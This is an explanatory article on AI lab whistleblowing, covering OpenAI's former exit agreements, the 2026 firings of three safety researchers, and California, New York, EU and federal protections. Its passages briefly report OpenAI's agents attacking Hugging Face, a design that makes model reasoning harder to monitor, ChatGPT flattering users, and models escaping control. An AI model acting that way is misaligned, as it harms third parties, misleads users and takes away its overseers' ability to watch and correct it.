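On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired two researchers who had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, along with a colleague. It had published the findings about five weeks earlier. The company says the three mishandled sensitive information, while they say they were doing their jobs. OpenAI had fired another safety researcher in a similar dispute in 2024. Until May of that year, it told departing staff that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

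### The exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity units, which entitled them to a share of future profits. Equity *vests* once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and a company normally can't take it back after that. But OpenAI's termination papers required departing employees to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. The release came with a non-disparagement agreement that barred them from criticizing the company for life. People who signed could not say that the agreement existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because of it or simply had no complaints.

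Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in April 2024. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, he gave up equity worth 85% of his family's net worth, which the New York Times later valued at about $1.7 million. He could publicly criticize OpenAI as irresponsible, but a separate confidentiality agreement still barred him from revealing its secrets.

Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox on May 17, 2024, a few days after Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned. Sam Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published extracts from company documents, including 2023 papers with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI wide power to cancel former employees' equity. The signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse, though it doesn't prove that he read the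 clause. OpenAI could also bar former staff from the organised sales where they could sell their units. In two cases Piper reviewed, it gave people only seven days to sign the papers.

Later that month, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo could presumably keep his equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise in return. OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is a weak defence because someone deciding whether to speak in 2023 could not have known that it wouldn't.

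Anthropic used similar terms on a smaller scale. In July 2024, after a public accusation on LessWrong, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged there that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and that some had been unclear about whether people could mention the clauses. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, was removing them from its standard agreements, and would not enforce the old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. Much less is public about exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

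### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Jacob Hilton signed by name. Six of the OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked there. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) says the letter aimed to let researchers raise concerns inside and outside their companies without fear of retaliation.

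The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate by withholding vested equity.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, provided that they protected trade secrets.
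- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. By then it had dropped most of the terms the first principle targeted.

The last principle is much harder for a company to accept. It would largely leave employees to judge when the other channels had failed, and an employee who judged badly might publish details that help a thief. As a safeguard, staff were to use an adequate internal process first, where one exists, but the letter did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate. Three months later, Saunders (2024) told the Senate that insiders needed a clear point of contact as well as legal protection. Insiders who can take a confidential document to an official with the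 power to act have less reason to give it to a newspaper.

Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported in July that whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up their right to government whistleblower rewards. If so, the old terms restricted private reports to the government as well as public criticism. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

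In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation. They asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, and Izmailov had spent time there before moving to reasoning research. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* adds that the company had investigated internally, but nobody outside the company knew what the two had allegedly leaked.

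In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had checked it for sensitive material first and that this kind of sharing was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential in it, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

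He thought the real reason was a memo in which he called OpenAI's protection against foreign spies badly inadequate. He had shared it with board members after a security incident, and HR had then given him a formal warning. By his account, OpenAI told him when it fired him that the memo was a major reason it was firing him rather than warning him again. An OpenAI spokesperson later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and disputed his description of the company's security.

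Both sides seem to agree that he sent a document outside the company. Whether it was sensitive is hard to judge without seeing it. A rough date for AGI would not help a thief much, although a company can reasonably object to staff circulating its plans. The memo, by contrast, went to directors, who are supposed to know about security failures, so OpenAI could not defend punishing him for it on grounds of secrecy. That is presumably why it denies having done so. Treating him as careless with secrets is also odd, since he was asking the company to guard them better.

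### The dismissals of October 2026

The most recent dispute began with a press leak. On September 1, 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* calls the technique "opaque recurrence", which roughly means that a model does more of its reasoning internally and writes less of it down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak.

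Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI's security team then called in Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

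OpenAI had some reason to question them. All three had raised concerns about designs that would make models harder to monitor, the subject of the leaked story. Balesni had circulated Greenblatt's proposal that companies avoid such designs, then helped write a similar one inside OpenAI. He says that he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

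But they also had a reason not to leak. In their October 8 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source and said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to The Information.

The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and put nothing in writing:

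| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason given, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face review | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Alignment evaluations; agreements between companies on monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details |
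| Jasmine Wang | Co-led work on the safety arguments for OpenAI's models | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

OpenAI has given several reasons for firing the three safety researchers without saying specifically what they did. At first it said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It then told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In another statement, it cited a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter had covered, and said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns (The Indian Express, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*).

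In late October, a spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this work, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. She also said Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem.

Critics find this hard to believe. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that three weak and different reasons, delivered at the same hour, look like a pretext. Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni made a similar charge on X, saying that the three fired researchers had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

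Some evidence supports OpenAI's side. Shortly before the firings, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. He had evidently kept his job until then despite criticizing the company openly. The blogger thezvi quotes the post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* and acknowledges that a company with good reasons for a dismissal may have legal and ethical grounds for keeping them private. The disappearing messages are also a problem, even if Korbak is right that many people in Silicon Valley use them as a basic security precaution. They removed evidence that might have cleared the researchers or confirmed OpenAI's suspicion.

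Still, OpenAI could say what kind of information was involved without revealing it. Readers can't tell whether the company fired three people for exposing a valuable secret or for using the wrong app. Balesni himself seems unsure of the motive. After the Journal's report, he wrote that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

The firings may have made remaining employees less willing to speak. Korbak said he was hearing from former colleagues who were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups, and Wang feared that staff would not be candid with auditors. Both have an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to say less to everyone.

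Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals on October 29. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information. They set a deadline of November 13.

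The researchers' letter warned that OpenAI might use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company instead signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on November 16, but all three researchers called the access too limited.

### When secrecy protects people and when it silences them

A lab has good reasons to keep some things secret. Anyone who stole a model's weights could remove its refusals and run it without monitoring, so a leak about how the lab stores the weights could endanger the public. Spying is also a realistic concern. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that police had arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI a few weeks before the firings.

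Model designs are a harder case. They are among a lab's most valuable commercial secrets, and Anthropic told its staff not to share them with METR when it gave METR's evaluators employee-like access in October 2026. But a design can be the danger an employee wants to report. Someone who believes the next model will hide most of its reasoning can hardly explain that worry without saying something about how the model works.

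The employee can leave out the technical details, as Balesni says he did. This protects most of the secret but perhaps not all of it, because just learning that a technique works can encourage a competitor to try it. Pachocki feared this kind of race towards models that nobody can monitor, and the researchers agreed with him. An outside reviewer who has promised confidentiality is therefore a much safer audience than the press.

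A secrecy rule is most convincing when the information would help someone copy or steal a model, the recipient is free to pass it on, and the employee had another way to get the warning to someone who could act. The known cases differ a great deal by this standard:

| What OpenAI restricted or allegedly punished | Does the need for secrecy justify it? |
|---|---|
| Former employees' criticism, under the exit agreements | No. Separate confidentiality agreements already protected its secrets |
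| Aschenbrenner's security memo to directors | No. OpenAI denies that it led to his dismissal |
| Aschenbrenner's document for outside researchers | Only weakly, if the line about AGI was the most sensitive part |
| Korbak's messages to an outside reviewer | Possibly. Contact was part of his job, so it depends on what he sent |
| Balesni's discussions of model designs | Possibly. The subject was close to a real secret, but he says he had permission |
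| Wang's opening of an executive's email | Hardly, if it was an accident that she reported at once |

The exit agreements are the clearest abuse because they covered opinions, and OpenAI dropped them while still protecting its secrets. The 2026 dismissals are harder to judge because the messages are private and some no longer exist. Someone trusted by both sides could examine whatever remains without publishing it. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which received the researchers' letter, has the authority to request such a review, though it is part of the company that fired them.

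Clearer rules might have prevented much of the dispute. The researchers say that OpenAI was still developing its policies on outside contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic told its staff in advance which subjects to keep from METR and that they should share the rest. Employees may disagree with those limits, but they know them before sending a message.

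## Which laws and channels protect insiders?

Ordinary American whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worries safety staff at AI labs is legal. A California law, SB 53, narrowed this gap in January 2026, but it protects only some of a lab's employees when they report a danger that breaks no law. A broader federal bill has been before Congress since May 2025.

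### Dangerous but legal

Suppose that in 2024 a researcher at an American lab believed a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that her company planned to release it without testing for this. The release would probably have been legal, so whistleblower law would have done little to help her if she had warned a government agency and lost her job for it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the signatories of that year's "Right to Warn" letter complained about this problem.

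California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees in every industry, also protects them only when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It doesn't cover contractors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that labs often use contractors to evaluate models and attack their safeguards, so some of the people most likely to notice a problem have no protection.

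Older federal laws help insiders in some cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission offers rewards for reporting securities fraud and has charged two investment advisers with exaggerating their use of AI, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An insider might therefore have a case if a lab lied to investors about its safety testing, but probably not if the lab admitted to them that it did very little testing.

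### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as large. Both lists have probably grown since.

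The main protections apply to a "covered employee", which FindLaw defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a lab loses control of a model, and harm caused by the theft of its weights. A dangerous-capability evaluator clearly qualifies. A security engineer who protects the weights probably does too, but someone who designs the chat window probably doesn't. The Institute for Law & AI expects that courts may have to decide who qualifies.

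Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible for protection. One advantage of this limit is that people whose job is to handle these risks are likely to make better-informed reports. But a danger can show up anywhere in a company, and an employee who can't tell whether she is covered may decide not to report it.

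A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control.

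This definition leaves out some obvious dangers. If a criminal directs a model to attack a power grid, the attack doesn't count, however many people it harms, because a human was in charge. Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents wouldn't count either. The threshold is also unusually high for a whistleblower law, and employees would have to estimate the harm from something that has never happened.

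SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes less extreme harms. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI alleged misconduct, which she denies, and said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns. Child safety concerns would rarely amount to a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so to be protected, someone in her position would usually have to show that she had reported a breach of some law.

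According to the text of the law on FindLaw, covered employees can report to California's Attorney General, any federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. They can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Labs may not make contracts that prevent these reports. A non-disparagement agreement like the ones OpenAI used until 2024 therefore couldn't stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, though it might still stop her from going to a newspaper.

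SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is immediate. The Institute for Law & AI also warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. This could matter to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to answer Representative Greg Casar's questions about the Hugging Face attack.

A large developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to raise these concerns anonymously within the company. It must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share the report with that person.

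**Remedies.** An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. She must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. During the case, a judge can order the company to stop the retaliation, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence.

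Lawyers disagree about how much a company can be fined for retaliating against an employee under California's SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) mentions civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation and says employees can claim damages. The Institute for Law & AI says the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 and the $1 million limit applies to other breaches of the law. The Institute's reading seems more accurate, because the section on employees contains no million-dollar penalty. A $10,000 fine would be negligible for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

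Whether employees can recover damages is less certain. The Institute and Greenberg Traurig say they can, but *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* in Tech Policy Press objects that the law doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages, and predicts expensive litigation over what a successful employee can recover.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a large Californian lab finds that its new model has crossed the company's biology threshold, and its leaders release the model without extra safeguards. An evaluator who ran the tests and a product engineer who read the results both report this to the Attorney General, and the lab fires them.

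If the lab's published framework clearly required those safeguards, the evaluator and the engineer each have a good case. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so ignoring the framework violates state law. The evaluator can rely on SB 53, and the engineer can use California's general law protecting any employee who reports a violation.

But if the framework only told the leaders to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and they decided it was, they may not have broken any rule. The evaluator can still report a catastrophic danger, while the engineer probably can't, even though he has read the same results. He could take his concern to the evaluator and let her report it, but the law wouldn't clearly protect him for telling her.

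| Situation | Evaluator | Product engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The lab clearly broke its published framework | Protected | Protected |
| It broke no rule, but the model could help kill more than 50 people in one attack | Protected | Probably not protected |
| It broke no rule, and the likely harm is smaller | Not protected | Not protected |
| They tell a journalist instead of the Attorney General | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |

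An insider doesn't have to be right to be protected, as long as the belief was reasonable. An evaluator can usually show this more easily because she ran the tests. An engineer who had only heard about the results would have a much weaker case.

The difference between the two employees matters a great deal because a rule as vague as OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk is hard to break. Vague wording therefore also takes away most staff members' easiest route to legal protection.

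Another weak point is that SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the people an employee may tell, so messages to them would not qualify as protected reports. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 would first have to show that they had made a protected report. Warnings to their own managers could qualify if they concerned a violation or a catastrophic danger.

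Even a protected report may not lead to any change. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a company hasn't broken the law. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' own incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change what it does. So the evaluator in the second row of the table might keep her job while the company continues to sell the dangerous model.

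### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI says that serious harm to one person can qualify. The product engineer in the example would probably be better protected in New York. The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, will impose safety duties on developers from January 2027. Employees should be able to report breaches of these duties under the general law.

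The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It covers employees, former staff, contractors and shareholders, and it protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, which the Institute considers a serious omission because both partners in a Bay Area couple often work in AI.

An insider in the EU can report inside the company, to a national authority, or to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025, the Office opened an encrypted online tool for anonymous reports. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

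The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, so it still leaves a gap when a danger is lawful. But the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, so a lab that ignored a serious danger would often be breaking the law. The main drawback is that the directive works through the national laws of EU members. It is likely to be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco, and it doesn't apply in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

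### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025, with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job. They could report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Unlike SB 53, the bill doesn't require that danger to involve a minimum number of potential deaths.

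Under the U.S. Senate text, insiders could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could sue if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include getting the job back, double back pay and compensation. No contract could waive these rights, even by requiring private arbitration first.

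Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want several changes. Their main objection to its scope is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The problem may be smaller than they fear, because the bill also protects someone who reasonably believes the company's conduct meets the definition. Still, it would be simpler to protect anyone who reports a serious danger.

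The bill also covers violations of federal law but not of state law. This is a considerable gap, since most American rules on frontier AI come from the states. An employee who reported that a lab had ignored its own safety framework, for example, would be reporting a breach of California law, and the bill would protect them only if they also reported a danger or a federal violation.

Employees of outside evaluators are also left out. Someone at a nonprofit that tests a lab's models may see the lab misreport the results, but she neither works for the lab nor has a contract with it. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a lab has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They point out that the Supreme Court extended a similar law on corporate fraud to employees of a public company's contractors.

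The remedies may not match how labs pay people. Double back pay is generous for someone paid mostly in salary, but Daniel Kokotajlo risked equity when he left OpenAI, and the law on equity that employees have not yet earned is unsettled. Gitau and colleagues also want explicit protection for visa status. A foreign researcher who loses her job may have to leave the country long before she wins her case.

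| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Government or law enforcement; people with authority at the company | Lawsuit; court orders; fine of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Violations of SB 53; catastrophic dangers | Attorney General; federal authorities; people with authority at the company | Lawsuit; court orders; legal fees |
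| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law; substantial dangers to the public | Public bodies; supervisors | Lawsuit; reinstatement; back pay |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of the AI Act and other EU law | Company channels; authorities; the public in limited cases | Set by each member state |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law; security weaknesses; failure to respond to serious dangers | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; people with authority at the company | Reinstatement; double back pay; compensation |

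The bill was still pending on November 5, 2026, according to Legal 500. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups supported the bill in writing to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which is responsible for it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

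A broader AI law could also protect insiders. The U.S. House of Representatives' June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included a section against retaliation. Its sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

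Insiders in California could lose protection if Congress replaced SB 53 with a weaker law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only less strict state laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and their new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists AI whistleblower protections among his plans.

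### Reporting inside the lab

Most concerns start inside the company, which is often the best place for them. A colleague can correct a misunderstanding within an hour, and someone with authority can delay a launch much faster than a court can. Before SB 53, OpenAI already had a policy on raising concerns and a hotline, and Anthropic already let staff report anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer.

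SB 53's quarterly reports to directors would be most useful when executives have already heard and rejected a warning. This happened to two OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. If they qualified as covered employees and had used the anonymous channel, the directors should have seen their complaint within about three months. The directors might still have accepted the executives' answer, but they could have questioned it before the attack.

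Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small team. If only four people saw a biology result, a report about it narrows the search to those four. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report. The law also doesn't specify who should run the reporting channel. If the company's own lawyers run it, they owe their duty to the company, not the employee.

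Under SB 53, an employee may use the channel if she believes *in good faith* that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has *reasonable cause* to believe it. An employee who reports a sincere but poorly supported worry has followed the rules, yet she may have no claim under SB 53 if the company works out who she is and punishes her.

Outside groups can help with these judgements. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, whose staff wrote the analysis of the federal bill, runs a service called Third Opinion. Insiders can use it to ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An evaluator could ask, for example, whether a type of test result is as worrying as she thinks. The Government Accountability Project and the National Whistleblower Center, which both endorse the federal bill, work with whistleblowers in many industries.

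### Signs of use

The best-known complaint under SB 53, about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, came from a watchdog group, so it didn't test the law's protections for employees. California's Attorney General must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, and those summaries should provide better evidence.

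Those figures will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that the labs have few serious problems, that they fix them internally, or that employees don't know whether the law covers them. The summaries will be more useful if they show what kinds of danger people reported and whether the state could do anything about them.

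## How far can insider accounts be trusted?

Whistleblower law can protect people who report a danger on reasonable grounds, even if they turn out to be wrong. Readers have the harder job of deciding whether an insider's account is true. Insiders deserve the most trust on events they saw themselves and much less on the odds of catastrophe. Most objections to their testimony apply more strongly to one of these kinds of claim than to the other.

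### Are the people who leave typical?

People who quit a lab and then criticise it are a small, self-selected group. Employees who think the safety work is adequate have little reason to resign over it, and newspapers are unlikely to report their views. A run of alarming resignations could therefore happen even if most staff are satisfied.

Some of the selection happens at hiring. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade, wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money created a pipeline of people into jobs at AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Some safety researchers were probably already worried when they joined the labs, so what they saw inside may explain less of their fear on leaving than readers assume.

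The best evidence on current staff is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. On the day the letter was published, the list of signatories had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A day later the total was 1,224 (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

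People who still work at the labs also worry about the pace of AI. The signatories include Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, and people who currently run evaluations at Google and Meta. Jacob Coxon signed while still at Anthropic, about six weeks before his resignation made headlines, and Jasmine Wang signed two months before OpenAI fired her. Seventy people added comments, and some closely resemble what former staff have said. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" to prevent new risks every few months. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, had seen competition put pressure on labs to cut corners on safety, although he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet.

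A signature is weak evidence for anything beyond the letter's text, which asks no company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". Several signatories had reservations even about the letter's modest request. Lauren Deason, who works on evaluations at Meta, wanted much more clarity about what deliberate pacing would mean.

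Signing also carried little obvious risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Allwork.Space also names the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI as supporters. The text doesn't accuse the companies of rushing a test or breaking a rule, and their leaders would have been unlikely to endorse it if it had. Even so, 267 people on the first day's list withheld their names.

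The list of signatories can't show what share of staff agree, because it gives no headcounts and doesn't record who disagreed or never saw the letter. It also includes recruiters and salespeople, who may know little about safety testing.

There seems to be no public survey of staff at the labs that would help show whether former insiders' views are typical. The nearest substitute is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Former staff who fear a catastrophe are therefore not a fringe among AI researchers. It is still unknown whether they are typical in thinking that OpenAI rushes its launches.

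### Knowledge that goes out of date

A former employee loses access to the models, the test results and the internal arguments on the day she leaves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big labs work with unreleased models, so even a careful outsider always sees older technology than her former colleagues do.

Those colleagues have trouble keeping up themselves. In a comment on the July letter, Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that recent progress had been "a shock" even though he had worked on capability evaluations for three years. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that he no longer wrote any of his own code, though a year earlier he had written it with some help from Claude. Someone who left a lab 18 months ago is likely to be badly out of date on what its best model can do.

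Other kinds of knowledge last longer. How a company handles bad news probably changes more slowly than its models, though a new manager or a serious accident can change it quickly. Knowledge of a past event doesn't go out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo claimed that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval, and journalists could still confirm the test in 2026. But people may treat an old event as a description of the present. Steven Adler's memory of OpenAI's inaccurate content filter is good evidence about the company he joined in 2020, but almost none about its filters today.

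Former insiders can also produce new evidence. In a May 2025 essay in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, Adler described testing whether OpenAI had fixed ChatGPT's sycophancy, its habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. His experience presumably helped him decide what to test, but readers didn't have to rely on his memory, because ChatGPT was public and others could test it too.

### Careers, rivals and equity

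Speaking out against AI companies can help a critic's career. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups among the rewards, but adds that these don't invalidate the warnings. Several former staff, including Adler and Geoffrey Irving, now do AI safety work that depends at least partly on public interest in the subject. Others joined competitors. The July letter lists Jan Leike, whose charge about "shiny products" did OpenAI lasting damage, as an employee of Anthropic.

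An insider who made a claim before having anything to gain from it is more believable than one who made the same claim to launch a book. An insider's interests also cast more doubt on some claims than on others. Someone who runs a safety charity has a reason to exaggerate the danger, but little to gain from inventing a detail that a former colleague could easily refute.

Equity usually creates the opposite incentive. A former employee who still owns part of a lab could lose a lot of money if her warning leads to a pause or spoils a stock market listing, so she has a reason to speak mildly or say nothing. Readers rarely know how much equity a critic still holds, and former staff could be more credible if they disclosed it.

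The labs' replies also come from interested parties. A spokesperson who denies that a test was rushed is paid by the company that ran it. Ignoring everyone with an interest would exclude nearly everyone with firsthand knowledge, so it is sensible to require more evidence for claims that help the person making them.

### Warnings as advertising

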